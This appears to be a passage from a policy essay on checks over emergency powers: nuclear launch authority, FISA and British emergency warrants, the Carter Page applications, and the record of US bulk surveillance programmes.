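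The police may learn of a plot when it is nearly over, so the warning time can be much shorter than the plot. If they discover it at a random moment, Kaplan's curve gives a 2.6 per cent chance that less than a week remains, and about a 10 per cent chance that less than 26 days remain. A judge who always took a week would be too late for roughly one plot in 40, even if recognizing the threat and making the arrests took no time.

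Real plots are not discovered at random times. An informant may be present from the start, while a suspicious purchase may come in the last few days. The police also set the end date in 28 of the 35 cases by making an arrest, so many of those plots would otherwise have lasted longer. The data omit plots that were abandoned or never discovered. The estimates are useful for judging ordinary terrorism but of little use for judging a group working patiently on a more destructive weapon.

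Most known plots against the United States also fail. *Jihadist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) counts 109 between January 1993 and February 2016. Its interim figures class 72 per cent as completely foiled, 9 per cent as partly foiled and 12 per cent (13 plots) as successful. These figures don't measure how early the police found the plots.

Kaplan also estimated how many plots were under way at a time by multiplying the rate at which plots begin by how long they last. With 3.06 plots a year lasting 0.74 years each, an average of 2.26 were under way at once, or 2.64 after an adjustment for the five plots he could not date. Judges could easily give three urgent cases their full attention, but it is hard to decide which requests should go first. According to the headquarters supervisor, Moussaoui's was one of hundreds of requests for intelligence warrants, and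 he warned that the process might take a few months.

### Waiting for evidence in 2006

Even when the police have found a plot and can stop it, they may choose to wait. In the summer of 2006, police were watching a group in London that planned to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. The plot ended on 9 August. Kaplan dates its start between 15 December 2005 and 15 May 2006, so it lasted between 86 and 237 days.

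The British had hidden a camera and microphones in a flat where members of the group were preparing the bombs. They wanted to keep watching to identify everyone involved and gather evidence for a trial. American officials pressed for earlier arrests because they feared the surveillance might miss a bomber. Then Pakistan arrested Rashid Rauf, a British militant who connected the group to al-Qaeda. News of his arrest could have alerted the London suspects, so the British police had to arrest them that night, sooner than planned.

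Nobody died, but the early arrests may have weakened the prosecution. In 2008 a jury convicted three men of conspiracy to murder but did not agree that they had meant to attack aircraft. Prosecutors proved that only at a second trial, in 2009. A few more days of surveillance might have recorded the men buying tickets. The need to convince a jury gives the police a reason to delay arrests, which uses up some of their warning time. The hidden camera made delay much less risky in this case, because the police would probably have seen the final preparations.

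The FBI had faced the same choice with Moussaoui. A supervisor at headquarters suggested following him to learn more, but the Minneapolis office arrested him to stop his training. The arrest was a sensible precaution, but it left the FBI without the telephone and financial records that it normally gathered before applying for an intelligence warrant.

### When the president has minutes

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps 10 to 15. Satellites can detect a launch almost at once, but ground radars need several more minutes to confirm it. After officers assess the signals and brief the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them in their silos, though launching them would not stop the attack.

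The American system deals with this by requiring only one person's decision. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2017), the chairman explained that only the president, not a general, admiral or defense secretary, can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, he proves his identity by reading a code from a plastic card. Another official confirms that the speaker is the president but has no say in the decision. The Pentagon's command centre then sends orders within two minutes. Blair (2020) adds in *Loose Cannons* that these orders contain the codes that unlock the weapons and go directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles.

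Several checks fit into those minutes. Two officers in a launch centre must turn their keys together, so neither can fire alone. Coded locks keep a thief or a rogue crew from using a weapon without the codes. These checks work quickly because the second officer is already in the room and the codes arrive with the order. But they don't constrain the president, who has the most power and faces the weakest check.

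Some officials noticed this gap in the 1970s. Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* recounts that Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked his instructors in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The following summer, amid reports that President Nixon was often drunk, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, to call him about any unusual orders. Neither Schlesinger nor the chiefs were in the chain of command for nuclear orders, so the president could have bypassed this informal check by going straight to the command centre.

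### Three false alarms

Two false alarms show how much depends on recognizing an attack correctly. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused warning displays to show false, changing numbers of incoming missiles. American bomber crews started their engines before officers identified the error.

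On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov's reasoning would have worked badly against an enemy who began with a small strike.

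A second source of information is valuable because it makes false alarms much easier to detect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system gives one serious false alarm every five years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 a year. An alarm is then 200 times more likely to be false than real. Now suppose officers also check a second, independent system, which wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. Both systems would wrongly show an attack once in 5,000 years, so a double alarm would be five times more likely to be real than false. Like the two nurses in Holmes's example, the second system protects against error but not malice. Checking it also takes time, and it would lose most of its value if one faulty computer fed both displays.

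The deadline can itself cause a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* compares a president facing an apparent attack, who may be pushed into retaliating against a false alarm, to a conductor on a runaway train. Adding another person to the decision might help, but only if that person is already on the call and is calmer or better informed than the president.

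### A second opinion on a first strike

A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first is usually under much less time pressure than one responding to an incoming attack. He might have been considering the strike for weeks, yet he can order it through the same procedure. According to *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, proposals to involve more people generally distinguish first use from second use for this reason. Second use covers responses to a nuclear attack already under way, or to a chemical, biological or conventional attack that threatens the existence of the state.

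After the 2017 hearing, the first in Congress on this subject for 41 years, Betts and Waxman (2018) proposed a check for first use only. The secretary of defense would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was lawful. Both can do this by telephone, so there could be time for the check even if the president had only an hour. Some members of Congress prefer to require a vote before any first use. There could be time for a vote in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but the debate would warn the enemy.

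The president chooses both officials and could replace them with people who would agree, but this would take time and alert others, which is useful even if he eventually succeeds. Allies also rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first against an overwhelming invasion, and an extra signature might make that threat less believable. This objection seems weak, since the check takes minutes and an invasion normally lasts much longer. A strike to prevent an attack that the president believes is about to begin is a harder case, because officials would have to decide quickly whether it counts as first use.

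The constitutional position is also uncertain. NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says there is little doubt that a president can respond to a nuclear attack in self-defence without prior authorization, but calls the wider division of war powers "notoriously murky". The rule would also not protect against the danger that the false alarms revealed, because a president who wrongly believed that missiles were on their way would think he was ordering second use, which does not require the certificates.

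General Robert Kehler, a former head of the nuclear forces, told the 2017 hearing that the military could refuse an illegal order. That protects against some abuses, but an officer has little time to judge whether an order is legal and may lack the facts. There was still no formal veto in November 2025, when The Republic of Agora (2025) described the defense secretary and other senior officials as advisers whose recommendations the president would probably consider.

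### How resilience buys time

The president has to decide quickly only if the missiles in their silos are too valuable to lose. Suppose launching in response to a false alarm would cause harm C, and waiting through a real attack would cause additional harm V because fewer weapons would survive to answer it. If p is the probability that the attack is real, launching at once makes sense only when pV > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + V). If the two harms are equal, the president needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If V is a tenth of C, he needs to be about 91 per cent sure, and if it is a hundredth, he needs to be about 99 per cent sure.

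Missile submarines at sea make V smaller, because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them in a first strike. A president who knows they will survive can wait for better information, or until the first warhead lands, and still retaliate. The decision may take hours or days, which leaves time for advisers to object. Britain's nuclear force depends entirely on submarines. The prime minister writes sealed instructions for their commanders to open if an attack destroys the government, so the most important deliberation can happen in peacetime.

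For this to work, someone with authority has to survive and be able to reach the submarines, or their commanders must already have instructions. Resilience also allows delay without requiring it. The United States has had missile submarines since 1960 and still keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before they are hit. Its procedures let the president decide in minutes even when there is time to wait. To benefit, a government has to change its procedures as well as buy the submarines.

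### How far this holds for a pandemic

Resilience can reduce the harm if officers wait too long to stop four people from releasing a pathogen in a railway station, though it cannot change when they plan to release it. This makes it safer to insist on better evidence before entering the warehouse. The same inequality applies, with V as the harm from a release and C as the harm from acting against innocent people. But V would have to fall a long way to justify delaying a single search, because mistakenly breaking into a brewery does little harm compared with even a modest epidemic. Resilience does more to justify delay before mass detention or a military attack, where C is larger.

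After a release, good defences also give a government more time to decide what to do. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become a million in about 40 days. If stored masks, cleaner indoor air and rapid tests slow the doubling time to six days, reaching a million takes about 80 days, which gives a legislature 40 more days to debate a quarantine. If the defences stop the outbreak from growing, the decision becomes much less urgent.

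The comparison with submarines is incomplete because submarines preserve the power to retaliate, which may deter another government but does not protect a city once deterrence has failed. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not be deterred, so pandemic defences have to protect people directly. Governments also cannot be sure that stored vaccines will work against a pathogen designed to evade them. Masks and clean air depend less on knowing which pathogen is coming, but they have to be in place before the outbreak. An extra 40 days of unnoticed spread would also cancel everything the defences gained in the example.

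## Permission before or judgment after: emergency surveillance orders

When a security agency has too little time to get permission for surveillance, the law can let it start at once and require it to justify the surveillance to a judge within days. The United States has allowed this for national-security wiretaps since 1978, and Britain has a similar rule for urgent warrants. Both countries normally require permission first, so one can compare prior permission with later review as checks on the same power.

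### How an individual order works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up the secret court that never received the FBI's request about Moussaoui. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven members from among federal judges. A federal officer applies for an order, and the Attorney General must approve the application before a judge considers it. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or agent is using, or about to use, the telephone line or other facility the government wants to monitor. The judge cannot consider an American an agent solely because of speech or other activities that the First Amendment protects. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government has to apply again. These orders name individual targets, unlike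 collection under Section 702, a later addition to FISA.

Only the government appears before the judge, because a target who heard about the application would change telephones or destroy evidence. The target is not there to challenge the government's case, as he would be in an ordinary trial, so the judge depends on the government to reveal the facts that count against its request. The court can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy, but they do not represent the target and cannot ask him for his side of the story.

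### Acting first and asking within a week

In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance without an order after concluding that the government cannot get one in time and that the evidence would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge when giving the authorization and apply for an order within seven days. Surveillance can therefore start before a judge approves it, but the standard of evidence is the same. The emergency route would not have helped the agents in Minneapolis if their evidence was as weak as the FBI's lawyers believed.

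The original law gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply. Congress extended this to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in July 2008. Lawyers now have seven times as long to write a proper application, but an unjustified wiretap can also run seven times as long before it must stop. In 2015 Congress added a narrower exception for a foreigner who enters the United States while an agency is lawfully monitoring him. The agency can continue for up to 72 hours if its head decides that a gap in monitoring would threaten someone's life or risk serious injury.

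If the judge refuses the emergency application, the surveillance must stop. The government cannot use what it heard as evidence in court or disclose it to any other official body. Federal officers also cannot use information about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The law makes the Attorney General responsible for checking that officials obey these limits, although he authorized the surveillance. FISA also requires the judge to notify Americans named in a refused emergency application, but the government can ask the judge to postpone the notice and eventually to drop it.

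### The British double lock

A ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025) describes Britain's "double lock" on warrants for the most intrusive powers. A Secretary of State must first approve the warrant, and then a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must agree that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A British warrant does not require a link to a foreign power, so it can cover a dangerous person who acts alone, which FISA could not do in August 2001.

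In an urgent case the minister can issue a warrant alone. Under section 24 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the minister must then inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued to approve or refuse it. A warrant issued on a Friday can run until Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officers to destroy whatever they have collected. This remedy is stronger than the American ban on using such material, because it does not rely on officials to ignore what is still in their files.

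The whole British system handles far more requests than the American court. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorized more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The total includes requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom, which IPCO's staff can approve. For 2023, IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives just under 360,000 authorizations across all powers and says that the judges refused few applications.

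The British commissioner depends on the government he oversees for both documents and money. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show him certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so, and he did not get them until September 2024. The Home Secretary sets his budget and is also one of the ministers who issue warrants. Her allocation for 2025/26 was about 4 per cent lower than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024. His office, IPCO, warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

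### What approval rates can show

Critics have long called the American court a rubber stamp. According to The Washington Times (2018), it rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, then refused 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017. Part of that increase may come from a change in how officials count. The office that runs the federal courts counts draft applications, which the government normally submits at least seven days before it wants a decision. The Justice Department counts only final versions, after the government has dealt with the court's questions or withdrawn weak requests.

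The two methods give very different impressions of the same year. The Justice Department (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. The courts' office counted 257 drafts, including requests for physical searches:

| Result in 2025 | Draft applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Refused in part | 15 | 6% |
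| Refused in full | 3 | 1% |

Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that James Boasberg, a former judge of the court, gave a privacy conference some examples of the questions its judges ask. They ask how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a computer, or that a contact was not innocent. These questions can expose a weak argument but are less likely to expose a missing fact, because a judge who has never heard of the fact has no reason to ask about it. High approval rates could mean that the government sends only strong cases or that the judges believe too much of what they read. Finding out which requires comparing the applications with the FBI's own files.

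### The Carter Page applications

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019) examined the surveillance of Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. According to the review, the FBI suspected Page of working with Russia, but government lawyers decided in August 2016 that the evidence was not yet strong enough for a surveillance order. On 19 September the FBI team received reports from Christopher Steele, a private investigator and former British intelligence officer, and immediately tried again. The court granted an order on 21 October and renewed it three times in 2017.

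The first application contained seven significant errors and omissions. The FBI repeated them in all three renewals and added ten more. The CIA had told the FBI in August 2016 that Page had been one of its "operational contacts" from 2008 to 2013. The FBI left this out, although it might have explained some of his dealings with Russians. The FBI also overstated how reliable Steele had been. Four judges approved the surveillance, as did the senior Justice Department officials who signed each application. The FBI team had not told those officials about much of the evidence that weakened its case.

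The inspector general concluded that the errors made the case for probable cause look stronger than it was. He did not say whether officials would have gone ahead if they had known everything. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders were legally unsupported. In *Brief for the United States*, Sauer (2026) writes that the inspector general found that the warrants lacked probable cause, but the passage the appeals court quotes does not include that finding.

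Page's case was unusually serious, but inaccurate applications were common. In a follow-up review of 29 other applications to monitor Americans, the inspector general's staff found errors or poorly supported facts in 25, and the FBI could not find the supporting files for the other four (Gordon, 2020). Most of these mistakes may have been harmless. The Justice Department's own 30 accuracy reviews found material errors or omissions in only two applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications*. Two in 30 is still a high rate for a court that hears only one side. At that rate, about 17 of the 254 final applications in 2025 would have contained a material error or omission.

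Congress tightened the procedure in 2024. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), applicants must now certify that the application is accurate and complete, and disclose facts that could clear the target. The same judge should normally hear every request to renew an order against an American, which makes it easier for the judge to notice when the evidence has not improved. These rules help prevent careless mistakes, but someone willing to hide a fact from the judge can also sign a false certificate, so outsiders still need to read the files.

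### Who paid, and what the target could learn

The inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, so they knew much more than any judge had known when approving the surveillance. But they published their findings 38 months after the surveillance began and more than two years after it ended. They also had an unusually strong reason to investigate, because the target had worked for a presidential candidate. A target without political connections would probably not get such a careful review.

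A court convicted Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer who had altered an email about Page's relationship with the CIA, and sentenced him to probation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order Regarding Use and Disclosure of Information* (June 2020) dealt with what the government could still do with the material. In 2024, Congress made discipline mandatory for officials who deliberately mislead the court. That should make later punishment more likely if somebody discovers the deception.

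Page learned of the surveillance from a Washington Post story, based on a leak, published on 11 April 2017. FISA requires the government to notify a target only if it plans to use the material against him in a trial or similar proceeding, and the government never charged Page. It gave such notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 and two in 2024. In 2025 it targeted between 500 and 999 people for electronic surveillance, so most targets will probably never learn that they were under surveillance.

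Even a target who finds out may be unable to win in court. Page sued in November 2020, less than a year after the inspector general's report but 43 months after the newspaper story. The trial judge thought it unclear whether he could have found enough evidence to sue earlier, but dismissed the case on other grounds. An appeals court then ruled in *Carter Page v. James B. Comey, et al.* (Childs, 2025) that he had waited too long. Page's lawyers called this a "Catch-22" in their *Petitioner Reply Brief* (2026), arguing that a victim has to sue as soon as he suspects secret surveillance, when he has too little evidence to avoid dismissal. The argument seems right about surveillance that stays secret, but it fits Page less well because he was publicly accusing the government by 2017.

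Judge Karen Henderson, who would have let part of the case continue, wrote that government misconduct had led "a pliant court" to approve the surveillance (quoted in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation). In April 2026 the government settled Page's claim against it for $1.25 million, a figure CBS News (2026) attributed to an unnamed source. In June the Supreme Court declined to revive his case against the individual officials. Because the payment came from an administration led by the man Page had advised, it is poor evidence that the courts would compensate someone the government disliked.

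### Shavell's conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when a society should regulate a dangerous activity in advance and when it should make people pay for the harm afterwards. He was writing about private accidents, but his four conditions also apply to surveillance:

| Condition | Control it favours | In a secret wiretap |
|---|---|---|
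| The person acting knows more than the regulator | Liability afterwards | The FBI knows more than the judge |
| The person acting cannot pay for all the harm | Regulation in advance | Officials seldom pay damages themselves |
| The victim may never sue | Regulation in advance | Most targets never learn of it |
| Regulation is costly because it covers every case | Liability afterwards | A few hundred applications a year are affordable |

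Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both permission beforehand and judgment afterward. This fits the Page case, in which the judges lacked information that the inspector general had, and the inspector general acted too late to stop anything.

Liability fails for very large harms because a defendant cannot pay more than it has, and no payment can bring back the dead. Suppose a laboratory with £50 million could spend £1 million on a filter that cuts the chance of releasing a deadly pathogen by one in 1,000. If a release would cost society £100 billion, the filter is worth £100 million to society. But the laboratory can lose at most £50 million in court, so the filter saves it at most £50,000 in expected damages. It will not buy the filter unless a regulator requires it to.

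Liability deters less when harm is hidden, even if the amounts are small. If a wrongful wiretap does £100,000 of harm and only one in 50 is discovered, damages equal to the harm create an expected penalty of only £2,000. To raise the expected penalty to £100,000, a court would have to award £5 million in each case that is discovered. The problem is worse with a guardian that could use its power against the courts, because it could reduce its chance of punishment to almost nothing.

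Unlike the businesses in Shavell's model, officials also rarely profit from taking a risk. Harsher punishment after the event might only have made the FBI supervisors in 2001 more cautious. It makes sense to punish lies more severely than honest errors, but investigators must be able to tell them apart.

### Acting outside the law, under short-term powers, or without interference

The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) proposed in *Chaos and Rules* that officials should sometimes break the law in an extreme emergency and admit it openly. The public, or its representatives, would then decide whether to excuse or punish them. For example, after a British warship attacked an American one in 1807, President Jefferson bought military supplies without Congress's permission and later asked Congress to approve the spending, which it did. Gross wanted to keep emergency powers out of the ordinary law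 because he feared judges would stretch them to cover lesser dangers. He also thought officials would act illegally only when the need was great, because they could not be sure of forgiveness.

Jefferson could easily tell Congress what he had bought, but an agency that has broken into a house or tapped a telephone may insist on keeping the details secret, and the public cannot judge an act it has never heard of. Critics such as David Dyzenhaus also object that Gross gives up on the rule of law when it matters most. A majority may readily forgive officials who abused an unpopular minority, much as group B let the sovereign take A's property in Weingast's game. Gross's proposal works best for a dramatic public act whose victims can make themselves heard.

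Ackerman would keep emergency action inside the law, with the short terms and rising majorities described earlier. In a legislature of 100 members, 41 could block an extension that needs 60 per cent, and 21 could block one that needs 80 per cent. This protects against an emergency that never ends, but it does less to protect an individual during the first weeks, because legislators vote on the whole set of powers and no judge has to approve each detention on its merits.

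David Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that Ackerman would let the government lock up people without good evidence against them, and argued that mass detention after September 2001 had caught almost no terrorists. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that anyone could keep an emergency regime as separate from ordinary law as Ackerman hoped. Cole's objection is the more serious one for a guardian, because a time limit shortens wrongful detention but does not help officers choose the right people to detain.

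In *Terror in the Balance*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. They think a judge who second-guesses the executive is more likely to do harm than good, because judges know less about the threat and work slowly. They also dispute that emergency powers grow with each emergency and do not shrink back afterwards, since governments have often given them up after a war. They accept that the executive will make mistakes, but see little reason to think judges would make fewer.

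They are right that a judge rarely knows more than an intelligence service. But the Page applications count against treating the executive as a single well-informed decision-maker, because the senior officials who approved them also lacked facts that the FBI team had in its files. If the team had expected no outsider ever to read those files, its superiors would have been even less likely to find out. In *No Reason to Believe*, Cole (2008) criticised the book more broadly for being much less sceptical about presidents than about judges.

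FISA's emergency procedure combines elements of each proposal. The executive can act immediately, as Posner and Vermeule want, but its freedom is limited to a short period, as Ackerman proposes. It must also seek approval afterward, as Gross proposes, although from a secret court instead of the public. Because each case goes to a judge, the procedure avoids the main weakness of Ackerman's votes. Its weakness is that the judge still hears only from the government.

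### A search within six hours

Suppose an informant tells the FBI at noon that two people working for a foreign terrorist group are keeping nerve agent in a rented storage unit and will move it at six. FISA has an emergency route for physical searches that resembles the one for wiretaps. The ordinary procedure, with a draft seven days in advance, is far too slow here. A duty judge might be able to approve the search in time. If the lawyers take two hours to write the application, the judge takes three to question them, and the officers use that time to reach the building, they could enter by half past five. Another round of questions could delay them until after the nerve agent has been moved.

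With an emergency authorization the officers might enter by half past one. With no check at all they might be there by one. The half-hour saved is unlikely to matter, so the main difference between these two arrangements is what happens afterwards:

| | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior permission** | A wrong address or a thin story, before anyone opens the door | The plot, if the judge takes too long; facts that the officers leave out |
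| **Emergency action, then review** | The plot; a search without enough evidence, within a week | The harm already done to an innocent tenant; facts that the officers leave out |
| **No check** | The plot | Both honest mistakes and abuse, unless someone inside complains |

Whether to wait for a judge's permission or search immediately depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the tip is true, q the chance that waiting for the judge makes the search too late, and s the share of baseless searches that the judge would stop. If V is the harm from a search that comes too late and C the harm from a baseless one, waiting is better only when (1 − p)sC > pqV. If p is one in ten, q is one in four and s is one half, waiting is better only if a baseless search does more than one eighteenth as much harm as a late one. That is plausible if the tip is about a store of stolen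 televisions, but not if it is about nerve agent.

The calculation covers only one afternoon, when acting with no check looks as good as acting under an emergency authorization. The difference appears over many searches, because officers who must explain each one to a judge within a week have a reason to keep notes and question a doubtful informant. Without that requirement, they can enter on weaker tips each time, or search the office of a journalist who has annoyed them and call it an emergency.

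Neither prior permission nor later review does much to stop officers from leaving facts out, because in both cases the judge sees only what the officers choose to write down. Random inspections could help. Suppose an independent inspector compared one emergency search in ten with the original files and detected every lie in the searches he checked. An officer who had lied about seven searches would have a 52 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The inspections could take place after the officers had secured the storage unit, so they would not take up any of the six hours.

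## Bulk surveillance in the United States: what it prevented and how it was abused

Since September 2001 the American government has run two surveillance programmes in which no judge approves the individual targets. One gathered records of a large share of the country's telephone calls until 2015. The other, under Section 702 of FISA, collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The public knew little about how either worked until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave secret documents to journalists. Officials responded with a count of the plots they said the programmes had helped to stop. Investigators with access to the secret files later checked that claim, which makes this an unusually good test of what broad, secret powers achieve.

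### Everyone's telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order businesses to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this could cover all of a telephone company's call records, because a few would turn out to matter and nobody could tell in advance which. The companies then sent the NSA new records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

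Analysts could start a search only from a phone number they reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step beyond. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, gave an example in its January 2014 report. If each number has 75 contacts that are new to the search, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third about 422,000.

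The NSA did not follow the rule about suspicion. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard. The government had misdescribed this list to the court for more than two years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The Board found no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. But the court had repeatedly renewed the programme without knowing about the problem because, as with Carter Page, it knew only what the government told it.

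### The claim of 54 plots

In June 2013 General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency's two surveillance programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist events. He later agreed at a Senate hearing that not all of these were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The telephone records had played a part in 12. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the classified material on those 12 and questioned the agencies about them. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had concretely changed the outcome, and none in which they had uncovered an unknown plot.

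The best-known example was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA had found Zazi through an email collected under Section 702. The telephone records then supplied a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. The Board thought the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect only once. He was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection had been illegal. The judges, who had read the classified file, added that the FBI had not needed the records to get its wiretap on Moalin, even if officials' public statements had suggested otherwise.

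Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a research institute in Washington, reached a similar result in January 2014 from public documents. They looked at 225 people charged with jihadist terrorism or killed since September 2001. The telephone records seemed to have started 1.8 per cent of the investigations, and Section 702 had started 4.4 per cent. Informants, tips from families and ordinary police work accounted for most of the rest. However, in about 28 per cent of the cases the documents did not show how the investigation began, and a secret programme's role would be hardest to see in those cases.

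Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, defended the telephone programme as a kind of insurance that had to succeed only once to be worth having. Seven years without a success do not prove him wrong, because a programme that would stop one attack every ten years on average has about a 50 per cent chance (e^(−0.7)) of stopping none in seven years. A lack of successes is therefore weak evidence for or against an institution meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

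The Board's stronger argument was that collecting everyone's phone records adds little, even in the rare case that matters, if investigators can get the same information by asking about one suspicious number. Officials said the records would have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, when he telephoned an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA already knew the number of that house, and the government could have asked the telephone companies for the records of that number alone.

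Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA asked them for those connected to a particular number. According to a later report by the Board, the new system cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019, and Congress let Section 215 expire in March 2020.

### How Section 702 reaches Americans

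Section 702 has a better record. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve certifications, which set out the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and the rules for collecting and searching it. Analysts then choose the targets. These must be foreigners whom the analysts reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have information about foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation or drug trafficking, but they need not have done anything wrong. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

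The Board does not call this bulk collection, because analysts pick each target. That is a fair distinction from the telephone records, but Americans' messages can still be collected. If a target in Karachi writes to his cousin in Chicago, the cousin's replies go into the database, although no analyst could lawfully have targeted the cousin. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans this affects.

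The FBI can see the raw messages only of targets connected to an open national security investigation, who make up about 3 per cent of all targets, or about 10,600 people. An agent can search these messages for an American's name, email address or telephone number without a warrant. The government argues that agents don't need one because it has already collected the messages lawfully. Critics reply that looking for an American's messages is itself a search of that American. A federal appeals court accepted in 2019 that such searches need their own constitutional justification.

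### Officials' best case

The staff report gives examples of what the programme has done since 2023. Section 702 helped American agencies discover a plan to attack a concert in Europe, and foreign police arrested the plotters before they could cause mass casualties. It helped the FBI warn a former senior official that Iranian hackers had been researching him. In 2023 the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after first identifying him. Searches for his name in the Section 702 data helped agents follow him when he changed messaging services. This case matters most to the dispute over warrants because searches for an American helped agents investigate a dangerous plot.

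Officials also cite how much they use Section 702. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, a morning intelligence summary, contained information from the programme. The CIA's director credited it with 70 per cent of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. These figures show that analysts rely on Section 702, but not what they would have missed without it. The telephone records had also contributed to successes, yet the Board found that they had made no difference to the outcomes.

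Still, the claims for Section 702 are easier to believe than those for the other programme. Section 702 supplies the contents of messages, which the police often cannot get from a foreign suspect in any other way. The Board's full membership found Section 702 valuable in 2014 and again in 2023. The 2023 majority was willing to displease the agencies, since it also wanted the surveillance court to approve searches of the collected messages for Americans. It saw much less evidence that those searches were valuable than that the collection was. The value of reading a foreign plotter's email does not by itself justify letting an agent look up any American who wrote to him.

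### Counting the improper searches

Critics often say that the FBI misused the database 278,000 times, but press accounts differ on what the number means. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, gives it as the number of searches for Americans in a single year. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, says that a surveillance court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The second version is right. The official yearly totals also rule out the first, since none is close to 278,000:

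| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 2,960,000 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures from 2022 onwards come from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, and the 2021 figure comes from an earlier government report. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. According to The Record, the 2025 count runs from December 2024 to November 2025.

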